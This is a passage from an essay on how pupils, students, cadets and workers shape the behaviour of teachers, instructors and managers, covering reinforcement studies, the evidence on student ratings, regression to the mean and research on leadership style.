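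This comes much closer to testing the reinforcement claim, because the pupils' attention depended on what the teacher had just said. But children who practise smiling and looking at their teacher are likely to seem more pleasant all day, and she may warm to them for that reason. A stronger design would have some children smile just as often but at random moments. If the teacher's praise rose only when the smiles followed it, their timing would explain the increase. Someone else also needs to check the children's counts of the teacher's remarks, because the children hope to change what they are counting.

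Several other researchers tried the idea in the 1970s. Carstens mentions a therapist, Fedoravicius, who could not get the parents of a disruptive teenager to carry out a treatment programme, so he taught their son to use reinforcement and extinction on them instead. In another project, a class of institutionalised delinquents worked to reduce a teacher's smoking.

### Young offenders who graphed their guards

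Carstens tried the method in a harder setting, a closed institution for young offenders near Stockton, California. Residents of the hall she studied were serving time for offences from petty theft to murder, and the staff controlled most of what the residents wanted. Five youths aged 15 to 18 set out to change five of the men in charge of them, called Youth Counselors.

The youths chose the targets. Some wanted more "positive strokes", the hall's therapy programme's term for remarks such as "The dorm area looks good today", and fewer negative ones, such as a complaint about cigarette butts on the floor. Others wanted fewer threats, often of being sent to bed early. Before meals, the counsellors stood in front of the seated youths for ten or twenty minutes, took attendance and commented on everyone's behaviour. The youths kept a tally on data cards, and Carstens kept her own to check theirs.

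After several sessions, the youths drew a graph for each counsellor, showed it to him once and asked him to change. They started with different men at different times, an arrangement called a multiple-baseline design. This makes it easier to distinguish the effect of the graphs from that of something affecting all five men at once, such as a change in the mood of the hall. Positive comments increased, and negative comments and threats decreased. Two of the counsellors later got feedback and praise after each session. Carstens judged that this phase was too short to affect their positive and negative comments, but their threats seemed to fall almost to zero. In most cases, some improvement remained at follow-up.

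The youths clearly influenced men who had far more power than they did, but it is less clear that they did so through reinforcement. Most of the change followed a single conversation that included a graph, which looks more like a polite complaint than conditioning. The counsellors knew what the study was for and had agreed to take part, so they had reason to behave well while five people counted their remarks. The youths also began to ask leading questions, such as how the day room looked, which made it easy for a counsellor to say something nice. The praise phase was the better test of reinforcement, but it ended when three of the youths were about to be paroled.

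Gorney-Krupsaw, Atwater and colleagues (1981), in *Improving Social Interactions Between Learning Disabled Adolescents and Teachers*, trained pupils instead of teachers because each pupil has many teachers, and training them all takes time and money. They also hoped the pupils would keep up their new behaviour because it would bring them better treatment. The researchers worked with six boys with learning disabilities at a junior high school in Kansas, and told them the aim was to encourage their teachers to be nicer to them. Over two weeks the boys practised three skills: starting a friendly exchange, responding to requests and asking properly for help.

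With training, the share of correct steps the boys performed in role-play rose from 22.2 to 77.8 per cent for friendly exchanges, from 40.3 to 97.3 per cent for responding to requests, and from 25.5 to 67.7 per cent for asking for help. But they used the skills inconsistently in their classrooms. Their teachers rated their behaviour as more appropriate but did not give them more positive attention. Negative exchanges became rarer and neutral ones more common.

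This was disappointing for the method, but it is weak evidence about whether teachers respond to reinforcement, because a teacher can't respond to smiles she doesn't get. The Kansas boys also learned mostly to be agreeable in general, although one skill included thanking a teacher for help, whereas Graubard's pupils had learned to make their warmth depend on what the teacher did. The teachers thought better of the boys but didn't offer more praise, which suggests that a teacher who is pleased with a pupil may leave him alone.

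### Teachers who escape by teaching less

Difficult pupils may influence their teachers much more than well-behaved ones do. Carr, Taylor and Robinson (1991), in *The effects of severe behavior problems in children on the teaching behavior*, asked 12 adults to teach four pairs of children, in which one child had problem behaviour and the other typically did not. The adults spent less time teaching the child with problem behaviour and gave that child a narrower range of tasks, mainly those that caused less trouble.

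Coercion theory explains this well. The child's outburst punishes the adult for setting a difficult task, and putting the task away brings relief. But there were only four pairs of children, and those in a pair may have differed in other ways that made one harder to teach. An adult might also put the task away for the child's sake. Carr and colleagues identified a harm that occurs whatever the adult's motive, because a child who gets out of the work misses the lesson. If he falls behind, the next task will be harder for him and he'll have more reason to make a scene.

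Scolding can be reinforced in the same way. Behaviour analysts observed five people with developmental disabilities and severe problem behaviour with their caregivers, some at home and some in a hospital unit. The problem behaviour was less frequent just after a reprimand than just before it. This lull may well reinforce the reprimand, even if the behaviour returns ten minutes later. Some of the lull might have come anyway, since caregivers presumably reprimand people when the problem behaviour is at its worst, but a caregiver has no way of knowing that. The observers did not follow the caregivers long enough to see whether they came to reprimand more.

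This may also be one reason teachers who learn a method for handling problem behaviour often stop using it correctly soon after the training ends. Forgetting and a lack of supervision could each account for some of the decline, but the pupil can contribute too. Suppose a boy throws his worksheet on the floor whenever the work is hard, and his teacher has been taking the work away. Her trainers tell her to stop, because removing the work reinforces the throwing. The next day she puts the worksheet back in front of him. Because throwing has always worked before, he throws it harder and then tips over his chair. If she then takes the work away, he calms down, and she has learned to expect disruption from the trainers' method and calm from her old one.

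Addison and Lerman (2009) looked for this pattern among teachers already trained to withhold the attention and the escape from work that might reinforce problem behaviour. They recorded how the teachers responded to their pupils and what the pupils did next. They concluded that adults may learn and keep using responses that work against the treatment because those responses let them escape the child's problem behaviour. The study analysed naturally occurring exchanges, so it can't prove that the pupils' reactions caused the teachers' lapses, but it does make laziness or stupidity seem a less likely explanation.

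The matching law can roughly predict how often a teacher will stick to the method her trainers taught her. Suppose that sticking to it brings her one reward a week, when her supervisor visits and praises her, and that backing down brings nine moments of relief a week. If the two kinds of reward were equally strong, the law would predict that she'd stick to the method about one time in ten. More visits from the supervisor would help only a little, because the boy is there every day. Teaching the boy to ask for a short break would probably help more. He could then get out of the work for a few minutes without tipping over a chair, and his teacher would get a calm room by doing what her trainers had asked.

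## Student ratings and the teachers who depend on them

A boy who tips over his chair can change his teacher's plans within seconds. University students influence their teachers more slowly, through questionnaires they fill in near the end of a course. They rate the teaching, often from 1 to 5, and the university averages their answers. Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, trace these questionnaires to the 1920s and report that nearly all North American colleges now use them. As Stroebe (2019) explains in *Excellence or ease?*, American department chairs and deans consult the scores when deciding on pay rises and tenure (a permanent post). In Britain, students' satisfaction counts towards the Teaching Excellence Framework, which assesses universities.

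Suppose a lecturer on a short contract sets a hard problem sheet every week and marks it strictly. Her students learn a lot but lose several evenings a week to the work. Just before the exam, they rate her 3.6 on average, below the department's 4.1. The committee that renews contracts mentions the rating to her. The next year she sets half as many sheets and marks them more generously, her average rises to 4.2, and the committee renews her contract. If the renewal makes her keep the lighter workload, her students have reinforced it through their ratings, although the committee delivered the reward.

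Student ratings differ from the classroom exchanges in Kansas or Stockton. No single student has much power, because in a class of twenty, one person who changes a 3 to a 5 raises the average by only 0.1. The ratings also arrive weeks or months after the teaching, so the lecturer has to work out what her students disliked. They may have simply ticked a box without wanting to change her methods.

Teachers' dependence on student ratings would do little harm if students gave the highest ratings to the teachers they learned the most from. Economists have tested this at two universities that randomly assigned students to teachers.

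### Students who did better later

In most universities, able students may seek out the best professors, which makes it hard to tell good teaching from good students. The United States Air Force Academy avoids this problem by assigning students at random in its compulsory courses. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used the records of 10,534 students there. They concentrated on introductory calculus, where professors had almost no way to grade their own students leniently. All the professors followed the same syllabus, gave the same exam and marked it together at "grading parties", where one professor graded question 1 for every student and another graded question 2.

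The students then had to take further courses that built on calculus, such as aeronautics, with new teachers. Carrell and West could therefore judge each calculus professor by how well the same students did both in calculus and in the later courses. They called the effect on later courses "deep learning". The effects were modest. A professor one standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) better than average raised students' results by about a twentieth of a standard deviation, whether in calculus or afterwards.

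Carrell and West ranked the professors by calculus results, by later results and by student ratings, then compared the rankings. Ratings correlated at 0.36 with calculus results and at −0.31 with later results, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no relationship and −1 is perfect disagreement. Students tended to give higher ratings to professors who helped them in the calculus exam and lower ratings to those who helped them in later courses. The professor who ranked last for later results ranked sixth for ratings and seventh for calculus results.

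The correlation of −0.31 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the rankings, so good teachers don't consistently get bad ratings. In an earlier version of the paper that covered more subjects, Carrell and West reported a milder finding, that ratings were "poor predictors" of later achievement. But lenient marking can't explain the calculus result, because the professors didn't control their own students' grades.

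The professors did see the exam in advance. Carrell and West suggested that less experienced professors may have kept closely to its material, while experienced ones taught the subject more broadly. Another possibility is that students who got a disappointing grade in calculus worked harder afterwards to make up for it. In that case, the experienced professors would get credit for their students' later results even though they had taught calculus badly.

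Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2011), in *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, found a similar pattern at Bocconi University in Milan, where most graduates take ordinary jobs rather than join the air force. They studied students who entered in 1998, whom the university had randomly assigned to a new class for each compulsory course. For each of 230 classes, they calculated how well its students did in later compulsory courses, allowing for factors such as class size, entry test scores and lecture times. The gap in later grades between students of a course's best and worst teachers averaged about 3 per cent.

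Students at Bocconi rated the more effective teachers lower. A teacher one standard deviation more effective than another got overall quality ratings about half a standard deviation lower, enough to move a teacher from the median to the 31st percentile. Teachers whose students got high grades in the same course received better ratings. Teachers usually marked their own students' papers, so generous marking could have raised those grades. But students filled in the questionnaires before the exam, so they weren't rewarding teachers for grades they had already received.

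Braga and colleagues also checked whether bad teaching had spurred students to catch up. When they adjusted for students' grades in all their previous courses, their estimates of the teachers changed little. This makes the catching-up explanation less likely at Bocconi, though it doesn't rule it out at the Academy.

### Why a student might prefer to learn less

To explain their result, Braga and colleagues proposed a model in which a teacher divides a course between teaching for understanding and drilling students for the exam. A student's grade is

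grade = m × h(e) + (1 − m) × c

Here m is the share of the course spent on understanding, e is the student's effort and h(e) is the grade that effort earns. The number c is the grade that drilling secures for everyone, however little they work. Students like high grades but dislike effort, so

satisfaction = grade − e²/(2a)

where a is ability. A given amount of effort costs an able student less.

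Suppose that drilling would get every student a grade of 24 out of 30. With a professor who teaches only for understanding, an able student gets 28 but dislikes the extra effort as much as losing 2 points, so her satisfaction is 26. A weaker student gets 25 but dislikes the extra effort as much as losing 4 points, so his satisfaction is 21. He has learned more and earned a higher grade than he would have from drilling, but he is less satisfied. If students rate professors by how satisfied they are, he will give the better teacher a lower rating.

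The model predicts that more able students will be better judges of teaching. At Bocconi, ratings did agree more closely with later results in classes with more students who had high entry test scores. Students also gave lower ratings on cold and rainy days, although the form asked about the whole course and they filled it in before that day's lecture. This weather effect suggests that mood affects ratings, but it doesn't show that the effort of learning worsens students' mood.

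### The case for asking students

For decades, defenders of ratings relied on evidence from courses taught in parallel sections with a common exam. If students can recognise good teaching, the sections that rate their teachers highest should also do best on the exam. In 1981 Peter Cohen pooled 68 such comparisons and reported an average correlation of 0.43, which many later guides for teachers repeated as settled fact.

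Uttl and colleagues found that Cohen's figure owed much to very small studies. With only five sections, a correlation has to be nearly 0.9 to be statistically significant, and journals are more likely to publish significant results. In 1953, one researcher reported a correlation of 0.89 in a study of five psychology sections and −0.80 in another study of five sections. Neither is a believable estimate of how well students judge teaching.

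Uttl and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.23 between ratings and learning across 97 studies, which fell to 0.12 when they corrected for the excess of striking results from small studies. In the 34 studies that allowed for students' earlier ability or knowledge, the corrected figure was −0.06, with a margin of error that easily included zero. They state in their paper's subtitle that ratings and learning "are not related". That is slightly too strong for the full set of studies, where 0.12 is distinguishable from zero, but a correlation of that size would explain only about 1 per cent of the differences in exam results.

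These studies compared ratings with learning in the same course, the comparison in which ratings had looked best at the Academy and Bocconi. The dispute is over whether ratings predict that learning modestly or hardly at all. In either case, ratings of 4.3 and 4.1 would not justify choosing one competent teacher over another.

Ratings might still identify disastrous teachers, because students attend the lectures and deans mostly don't. Students could report on a questionnaire that a lecturer is incomprehensible or keeps cancelling classes, even if their ratings can't rank the lecturers who do their jobs properly. The random-assignment studies didn't test this directly. The Academy's last-ranked professor had the sixth-best ratings, which is awkward for this argument. But calculus results wouldn't necessarily expose a lecturer who insults his students, and a university should want to know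 about him.

Ratings can do badly even when universities ask about learning rather than enjoyment, though poor questions may also be part of the problem. The Academy asked students how much they had learned, whether the teaching was clear and whether the instructor knew the material. Carrell and West published results for six questions, and higher marks on every one went with worse performance in later courses. At Bocconi, more effective teachers also tended to get lower ratings for the clarity of their lectures.

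Better-worded questions can't give students information they don't yet have. A student in his first term can say whether he followed the calculus lectures, but he has little idea whether they will help him with aeronautics. Asking him again after the aeronautics course might help, but his answer would come at least a term later, possibly after the university had decided whether to renew the calculus lecturer's contract.

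A university might reasonably care about students' satisfaction for its own sake. Braga and colleagues considered this view but doubted that most people think universities should maximise satisfaction at the expense of learning.

### Whether teachers give students what they reward

WUTC (2014), an American public radio station, reported Pellizzari's claim that ratings may "measure, and thus motivate, the opposite of good teaching". The negative correlation between ratings and later grades at Bocconi supports the claim about measurement, but it can't show that ratings lead teachers to change what they do.

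The model that Pellizzari and his co-authors proposed treats the share of time spent on understanding as a fixed trait of each teacher. If a university keeps the teachers with the highest ratings, it may gradually fill its departments with people who drill students for exams, even if none of them ever changes a lecture. Students would then influence which teachers stay, whereas Skinner's claim was about changes in a teacher's own practices.

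The psychologist Wolfgang Stroebe argues that ratings do change how individual teachers behave. Students need good grades and teachers need good ratings, so each side has something the other wants. Stroebe (2020) concluded in *Student Evaluations of Teaching Encourages Poor Teaching and Contributes to Grade Inflation* that ratings "empower students to shape faculty behavior", and that students use this power to reward lenient teachers and punish strict ones. In *The Dysfunctional Atmosphere of Higher Education: Games Professors Play*, Crumbley (1995) had already described instructors who raised grades and cut coursework to improve their scores.

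There is fairly good evidence that lenient grading brings better ratings. A simple correlation between the two proves little, because a good teacher's students may deserve high grades. In 1999, Krautmann and Sander allowed for how much students had learned and still found that teachers who gave higher grades received better ratings.

A 2004 policy change at Wellesley College provides a stronger test. The college told departments to keep average grades in most introductory and intermediate courses at or below B+. Kristin Butcher, Patrick McEwan and Akila Weerapana, economists at the college, compared departments that had to lower their grades with departments whose grades already complied. Ratings of professors fell in the departments that had to lower their grades. Because the college imposed the change, professors' popularity or skill can't easily explain why grades and ratings fell together.

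Wellesley's professors graded more strictly because the college told them to, so this is evidence about how students respond to grades, not how teachers respond to ratings. For evidence about teachers' responses, Stroebe (2016), in *Why Good Teaching Evaluations May Reward Bad Teaching*, relies largely on timing. American universities began routinely using ratings to assess teachers in the 1980s, and grades rose over the following decades. Stroebe cites the University of North Texas, where the average grade rose from 2.49 in 1984 to 2.86 in 2005 on a scale that usually stops at 4.

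Other changes over those two decades could also have raised grades. Students may have arrived better prepared or chosen easier subjects, and universities may have become more anxious about losing students who failed. Grades rose faster at private colleges, which an article from the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) links to their emphasis on "customer satisfaction". A college that treats students as customers might well take ratings more seriously, but it might also discourage harsh grading in other ways, which could raise grades even if nobody looked at the questionnaires.

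It is also hard to tell how much of the more recent grade inflation came from professors' fear of bad ratings. In October 2025, Harvard's Office of Undergraduate Education reported that more than 60 per cent of undergraduate grades were As, compared with about a quarter twenty years earlier. A faculty committee responded in February 2026 by proposing to limit As in each course to a fifth of the students, plus four. A cap could help strict graders whatever caused the inflation, because a professor who gave few As would no longer stand out.

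A better test would follow the same teachers before and after they got tenure. If they had been marking generously to protect their careers, the grades they give should fall once their jobs were safe, while those given by colleagues still waiting for a decision should not. Comparing senior and junior teachers at one time is a poor substitute. At the Academy, the students of associate and full professors did worse in calculus and better in later courses than the students of lecturers. Senior professors may have felt freer to ignore their ratings, but experience and training could also account for the difference, since the lecturers there are typically younger officers with master's degrees.

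Stroebe's account is plausible, but the evidence that students reward leniency is stronger than the evidence that teachers become lenient in response. Even a teacher who wanted to follow her ratings would find it hard to tell what had changed them. If individual students' ratings typically vary by about one point, chance alone will often move the average of a class of twenty by about 0.3 from one year to the next (√(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 0.32). A lecturer who drops her weekly problem sheets and sees her average rise from 3.9 to 4.1 therefore has no good reason to think dropping them helped, but she is unlikely to bring them back.

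## Instructors whose methods are reinforced by chance

A lecturer is most likely to change her course after a year of bad ratings, since she has little reason to change it after good ones. Bad ratings are usually due in part to bad luck, such as an early-morning timetable or a few students who dislike mathematics. She probably won't be as unlucky the next year, so her ratings will probably rise even if her changes make no difference. If she has dropped her problem sheets, she will think dropping them raised her ratings.

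Statisticians call this regression to the mean. When luck plays a part in a result, a less extreme result usually follows an extreme one. According to *Regression Toward the Mean*, a page in the online textbook OnlineStatBook, this happens whenever the correlation between two tests is less than perfect. Nothing pulls the second result towards the average. A student who did unusually well because the exam skipped her weakest topic will probably have ordinary luck next time and score lower.

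The best-known instructors to be misled in this way taught at a flight school. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky described them in *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), drawing on what they said was the experience of one of them. The instructors had taken psychologists' advice to praise every well-flown manoeuvre, but after a while they objected that high praise for a difficult manoeuvre usually made the next attempt worse. That version mentions only praise. In another account by the same pair, quoted in ScienceBlog's *Ignore statistics at your peril*, the instructors had also noticed that cadets usually improved after harsh criticism of a rough landing. The instructors concluded that criticism helps people learn and praise harms them.

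Kahneman later recalled answering the instructors with a demonstration. He had each instructor throw two coins at a target behind him, without seeing where the first landed. Most of those who did best on the first throw did worse on the second, and most of those who did worst improved, although nobody had praised or criticised them between throws.

### The odds in favour of shouting

Suppose an observer scores a cadet's landings so that 0 is his average, higher scores are better, and 1 is one standard deviation. The scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, and r is the correlation between one landing and the next. Then

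expected next score = r × last score

spread around that expectation = √(1 − r²)

If r is 0.5, the expected score after a bad landing of −1.5 is −0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.866. The next landing will be better unless it scores more than 0.75 below that expectation, or 0.866 standard deviations (0.75/0.866), so the chance of improvement is about 81 per cent. By symmetry, a good landing of +1.5 has the same chance of being followed by a worse one.

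An instructor who shouts after twenty landings scored −1.5 will see about sixteen improvements. If he praises twenty landings scored +1.5, he will see about four improvements and sixteen declines. In his records, shouting appears to work four times as often as praise, although neither has had any effect on the cadet.

Shouting would still look effective in the records even if it did harm. Suppose a shout makes the next landing 0.3 worse than it would have been, and praise makes it 0.3 better. After a landing of −1.5 and a shout, the expected score is −1.05, and the chance of an improvement is still about 70 per cent. After a landing of +1.5 and praise, the chance of a decline is also about 70 per cent. An instructor whose shouting made cadets worse pilots could therefore shout for a whole career and usually see them improve straight afterwards.

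The size of the effect depends on how consistent the cadet is. If r were 0.9, the chance of an improvement after a landing of −1.5 would be 63 per cent, and if each landing were pure luck it would be 93 per cent. Kahneman and Tversky also pointed out that progress from one manoeuvre to the next is slow. A cadet who gained 0.75 with every landing would have an even chance of improving on a landing of +1.5, so praise would no longer look harmful.

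The instructors were wrong to treat what they had seen as evidence that shouting worked, because they would have seen much the same thing whether it helped a little, harmed a little or did nothing. Shouting may still help some cadets, and none of this proves that the psychologists were right about praise.

This mistake is easy to make. Kahneman and Tversky described the flight school to psychology graduate students, who had studied regression, and asked what the psychologist should say to the instructors. None of them mentioned regression. They suggested that praise might not work on pilots, or might make them overconfident, and some doubted that the instructors had observed the cadets accurately. The same students did badly on a simpler question about the true IQ of someone who scores 140 on a test. A score that high probably includes some good luck, so the true IQ is probably lower, but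 73 of the 108 students gave a range centred on 140.

Kahneman and Tversky thought the flight school illustrated a sad pattern in ordinary life, in which people tend to praise others after good behaviour and punish them after bad behaviour, and so are "most often rewarded for punishing others, and punished for rewarding". If this reinforces punishment, people should punish more often over time. The flight-school story can't confirm that, because it describes what the instructors believed, not how often they shouted.

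### Leaders whose subordinates performed at random

Notz, Boschman and Bruning (2001), in *Punishment Without Cause*, tested the prediction in a field experiment with leaders whose subordinates' performance was entirely random. Leaders can't improve random performance, but regression to the mean is then at its strongest, so punishment should increase and rewards should decline. Schaffner had posed a similar problem in 1985 by having people praise or reprimand a simulated pupil whose behaviour did not depend on either.

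The results only partly supported Kahneman and Tversky's argument. Leaders who believed their subordinates had high ability punished them more over time, as predicted, but their use of rewards changed little. Leaders who believed their subordinates had low ability gave fewer rewards over time, also as predicted, but punished them about as much as before, and the pattern in this group was not statistically significant.

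Chance rewards for punishing seem to have influenced the leaders less than they would a pigeon in a box, since the leaders' beliefs about their subordinates affected how they responded. Even the increase in punishment may have another explanation. A leader who thinks a subordinate is able may blame poor results on laziness and get angrier with each one, so that he punishes more often without any reinforcement. An experimenter could check this by programming poor results to come in long runs, so that improvement seldom followed punishment. If leaders still punished more over time, the improvements could not be the reason.

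### Pigeons fed by a clock

Skinner had described habits that grow out of coincidence long before the flight school became famous. In the experiment reported in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), he reduced pigeons to 75 per cent of their well-fed weight and put each one in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock swung a food hopper into place for five seconds at regular intervals, whatever the bird was doing. An interval of fifteen seconds was very effective at producing such habits.

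Six of the eight birds developed habits so distinct that two observers could agree perfectly when counting them. One bird turned anticlockwise around the cage, making two or three turns between feedings. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums. Skinner's explanation was that a bird did more of whatever it happened to be doing when the food arrived, which made it more likely to be doing the same thing when the food next arrived.

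Skinner got one bird to hop from side to side by using a clock to deliver food once a minute. When he turned off the clock, the bird made more than 10,000 hops before it almost stopped. The hopping returned when he turned the clock on again. After he extinguished the hopping a second time and restarted the food, the bird began to walk around the cage instead. He called the behaviour "a sort of superstition" and compared it to the rituals of card players who want to change their luck.

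Later researchers accepted that the birds acquired habits but doubted that coincidence produced them. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) repeated the experiment and proposed an alternative called stimulus substitution. On this account, a signal that food is coming triggers the same behaviour as food itself, as a bell made Pavlov's dogs salivate. A hungry pigeon should therefore peck, whatever it was doing when the hopper first appeared.

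Timberlake and Lucas (1985) compared stimulus substitution with Skinner's account and proposed a third. Their pigeons mostly directed their behaviour at the wall. Pecking appeared only sometimes, in particular strains or after long training, which stimulus substitution has difficulty explaining. When the researchers put the food hopper in the floor at the centre of a large chamber, the birds circled instead, much as pigeons do when looking for food on the ground. Timberlake and Lucas concluded that the habits probably come from pigeons' natural food-searching behaviour, and that frequent feeding and the layout of the cage bring them out.

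In a passage from the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection*, Skinner wrote, "I am quite sure of my original observation," and added that he had often repeated it as a lecture demonstration. But his critics mainly disputed the explanation, and repeating the demonstration doesn't settle that. His more useful point is that the ritual's form is unpredictable. If coincidence selects the habit, different birds should do very different things, as they seemed to in 1948. If the habit comes from foraging, moving the hopper should change most birds' behaviour in the same way, which is roughly what Timberlake and Lucas found. Their result makes the foraging explanation more convincing, although coincidence could still favour one foraging movement over another.

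The same distinction applies to the flight instructor. He may first shout because a rough landing frightened him, without any earlier reward for shouting. Regression to the mean would help to explain why he keeps doing it. Skinner said much the same about a bowler who twists his arm after releasing the ball, as if he could still steer it. He was interested in why the twisting persists, whatever its original form.

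The instructor is more like the bowler than the pigeon. A pigeon's first pairing of a movement with food is a coincidence, since the food, delivered by a clock, could easily have arrived during a different movement. The instructor's shouts and the cadet's improvements go together reliably, because a bad landing provokes a shout and is usually followed by a better landing. Skinner noticed that the bowler's twisting and the ball's path are also connected, and that the connection "was established before the ball left the bowler's hand". The instructor's superstition should therefore be harder to lose than the pigeon's, because about four shouts in five will seem to work as long as he saves them for landings of about −1.5.

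### What the cadet contributes

In his pigeon paper, Skinner wrote that calling a reinforcement contingent on a response "may mean nothing more than that it follows the response". By that standard, a cadet's better landing can reinforce an instructor's shouting even if the shouting did nothing to improve the landing. The cadet's performance can therefore shape the instructor's methods without the cadet trying to do so.

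The cadet would probably have landed better the next time whatever the instructor did. If an experimenter replaced the cadet with a table of random numbers, the instructor would get the same encouragement to shout. At the supermarket checkout, by contrast, the boy stops screaming because his father has given him the sweets, and he would have carried on if his father had refused.

The cadet could gain influence of his own only by making his flying depend on how the instructor treats him. He could fly carelessly after a shout and take special care after praise, as Graubard's pupils smiled only when their teacher was pleasant. Until he does, his landings reinforce a method he probably dislikes, and he has no say in it, so this can hardly be called control by the cadet.

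Regression may also account for part of the lull that behaviour analysts observed after caregivers' reprimands.

### How an instructor could find out

Learning about regression doesn't seem to be enough to recognise it, since the graduate students had been taught about it and still missed it. To get a comparison that regression can't distort, an instructor could toss a coin after every bad landing, criticise the cadet if it came up heads and say nothing if it came up tails. Both groups of landings would be equally bad on average, so regression alone would make the next landings better by about the same amount in each group. If 81 per cent of cadets improved after criticism and 81 per cent improved after silence, he would know that his criticism had done little. He could test praise the same way after good landings.

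The coin matters because an instructor who chose when to stay silent would probably save his criticism for the worst landings, which have the most room to improve. Alternating a month of criticism with a month of silence would also help, if he judged each month by all its landings. He would then be testing his own habits with the on-and-off method that Skinner recommended for identifying a reinforcer.

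Such tests need more cases than most instructors expect. If criticism makes the next landing 0.3 standard deviations worse, an instructor would need about 130 bad landings in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the harm. He would do better to pool his records with those of other instructors. The Hechinger Report's *Putting praise to the test* describes a comparison of this kind in schools, a randomised trial with more than 100 teachers and almost 1,500 middle-school pupils in two St. Louis districts. Coaches encouraged teachers to make three to five statements of praise for every reprimand. In such a trial, the behaviour of pupils whose teachers were not coached shows how much would have changed anyway.

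Few workplaces could collect the 260 bad results that the instructor's test requires. A manager who reviews ten people every quarter sees forty results a year. If one in six is bad, he would need about forty years.

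## Managers whose style follows their workers' performance

Most research on leadership in the 1950s and 1960s was correlational. Researchers at the University of Michigan had studied supervision and productivity among office staff and railway workers. Management writers such as Rensis Likert and Douglas McGregor argued that a boss's behaviour affects how well his subordinates perform. The practical lesson seemed to be that considerate managers produce good workers.

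The evidence that a boss's style affects workers' performance was thin. Researchers usually scored bosses on "consideration", roughly warmth and respect towards subordinates, and on "initiating structure", which means organising their work for them. *"Consideration," "Initiating Structure," and Organizational Criteria* (1966), a review of these studies, reported mostly low to moderate correlations with results at work. Almost all the studies had measured the boss's style and the results at the same time. As with harsh parents and aggressive children, the influence could have run the other way, since a foreman has less reason to shout when his team beats its targets.

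### Foremen who believed a false report

In 1968, Lowin and Craig tested whether a worker's performance affects how managers treat him. They put participants in charge of a subordinate who was secretly working for the experimenters and followed a script to act either competently or incompetently. Participants supervised him more closely and treated him with less consideration when he acted incompetently. Because the script determined how well he worked, their management style could not have caused his performance.

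Farris and Lim (1968), in *Effects of Performance on Leadership, Cohesiveness, Influence, Satisfaction, and Subsequent Performance*, went further and did not alter the subordinates' behaviour. They divided 200 male students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology into 50 groups of four for a role-play set in a car company. In the role-play, three workers assemble fuel pumps and swap jobs every hour. Their foreman wants each man to stay at the job he does fastest, but the workers expect that to be boring. Each group had twenty minutes to agree on a solution.

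In 20 groups, the foreman read in his instructions that his team produced 125 per cent of the company average and was among the ten best of the company's 50 teams. In another 20, he read that his team produced 75 per cent of the average and was among the ten worst. These figures were fictional, as none of the teams had ever made a fuel pump. The other ten foremen, and the workers in all 50 groups, got the standard instructions.

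The workers then rated their foremen on seven-point scales. Foremen who thought they had a strong team scored 4.2 for recognizing good work, while those who thought they had a weak team scored 2.9. For being punitive or critical, the strong-team foremen scored 1.8 and the weak-team foremen 3.6. Of 18 such comparisons, 11 were statistically significant. Student observers sat in on 24 of the groups and described the foremen much as the workers did.

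The foremen of supposedly weak teams nagged their workers more but expected less of them. The workers reported more unreasonable pressure (3.5 against 2.8), but lower standards (3.9 against 5.1) and less effort to make the group feel proud of itself. They were no more likely to say that the foreman tried to impose his own solution.

The friendlier treatment didn't lead to better solutions. The best solutions combined the advantages of the old and new ways of working, and 7 of the 20 supposedly strong teams found such a solution, compared with 10 of the 20 supposedly weak teams. That gap could easily be due to chance, and a twenty-minute discussion can't show what months of recognition would do. But anyone who had seen only the correlation between supposed performance and kindness would have wrongly concluded that the kindness came first.

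This is strong evidence that performance influences managers, but only in the broad sense, because the figure the foreman had read was a cue, not a reward. A real sales team could be treated the same way after a recession caused a bad quarter, even if its members had worked harder than ever.

### Bosses with real subordinates

A foreman in a role-play has no history with his team, so researchers also followed people in real jobs. In a study published in 1975, Greene surveyed managers and their subordinates more than once. Subordinates' performance seemed to influence how their managers later behaved, while managers' consideration seemed to influence how satisfied their subordinates later were. Farris had also found, in a 1969 study, that performance was more closely related to leadership climate when he measured performance first.

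In an older experiment, reported by Jackson in 1953, supervisors moved to different work groups, and their new subordinates described them in much the same terms as the old ones had. This suggests that supervisors keep their style when they change groups. It needn't contradict Greene, because a supervisor who moves from one competent group to another has no reason to change.

*Leader-Member Exchange and Performance* is harder to reconcile with him. It pools evidence on the quality of the relationship between a leader and each follower. This evidence suggests that a good relationship leads to better performance of the job's main tasks, but shows no sign that performance improves the relationship or that each improves the other. Part of the disagreement may be due to what researchers measured. A boss can criticise a worker more this month without the relationship changing much, and some bosses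 still like workers who perform badly. Still, if workers' performance shapes their managers, we would expect some trace of it in this evidence.

Most studies of how managers respond to poor work report an effect. Scully, Sims and colleagues reviewed them in *Tough Times Make Tough Bosses* (1996) and listed eight responses. Leaders criticise and punish more, supervise more closely and give more orders. They are less supportive, and they consult, praise and delegate less. The eighth response is a greater emphasis on performance, for which the reviewers cite Farris and Lim. That is only partly right, because the foremen in that study applied more pressure to supposedly weak teams but also held them to lower standards.

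Scully and colleagues then asked whether chief executives respond in the same way to a whole company's results. Subordinates at 56 high-technology firms described their chief executives, and those at the poorer-performing firms generally described a tougher boss. The firms' results came first, which supports the idea that performance affects style, but this doesn't show that any one executive changed. Boards tend to replace leaders after bad results, as Scully and colleagues note, and a failing company's board may well choose somebody tough. Hard times may also require quick decisions, leaving less time to consult anyone.

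The toughest style in their scheme, the "strongman", includes reprimands that don't depend on how well the subordinate has performed. If bad results bring out this style, the company's losses may have made the boss harsh, but a finance director can't get fewer reprimands by doing her own job well.

A manager's superior can also make him harsh. Michaelsen (1972), in *Leader Orientation, Leader Behavior, Group Effectiveness, and Situational Favorability*, observed that a supervisor may yell at his subordinates because his boss expects him to be "tough". The supervisor might stop after his boss attends a human relations workshop, even if neither the supervisor's beliefs nor his subordinates' work has changed.

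### Whether workers reward their bosses' methods

A single production report is not enough to test whether workers' performance reinforces a manager's methods. Sims and Manz came closer to such a test in 1984 by studying what leaders said. Scully and colleagues cite their work, among other studies, as evidence that poor performance affects leaders.

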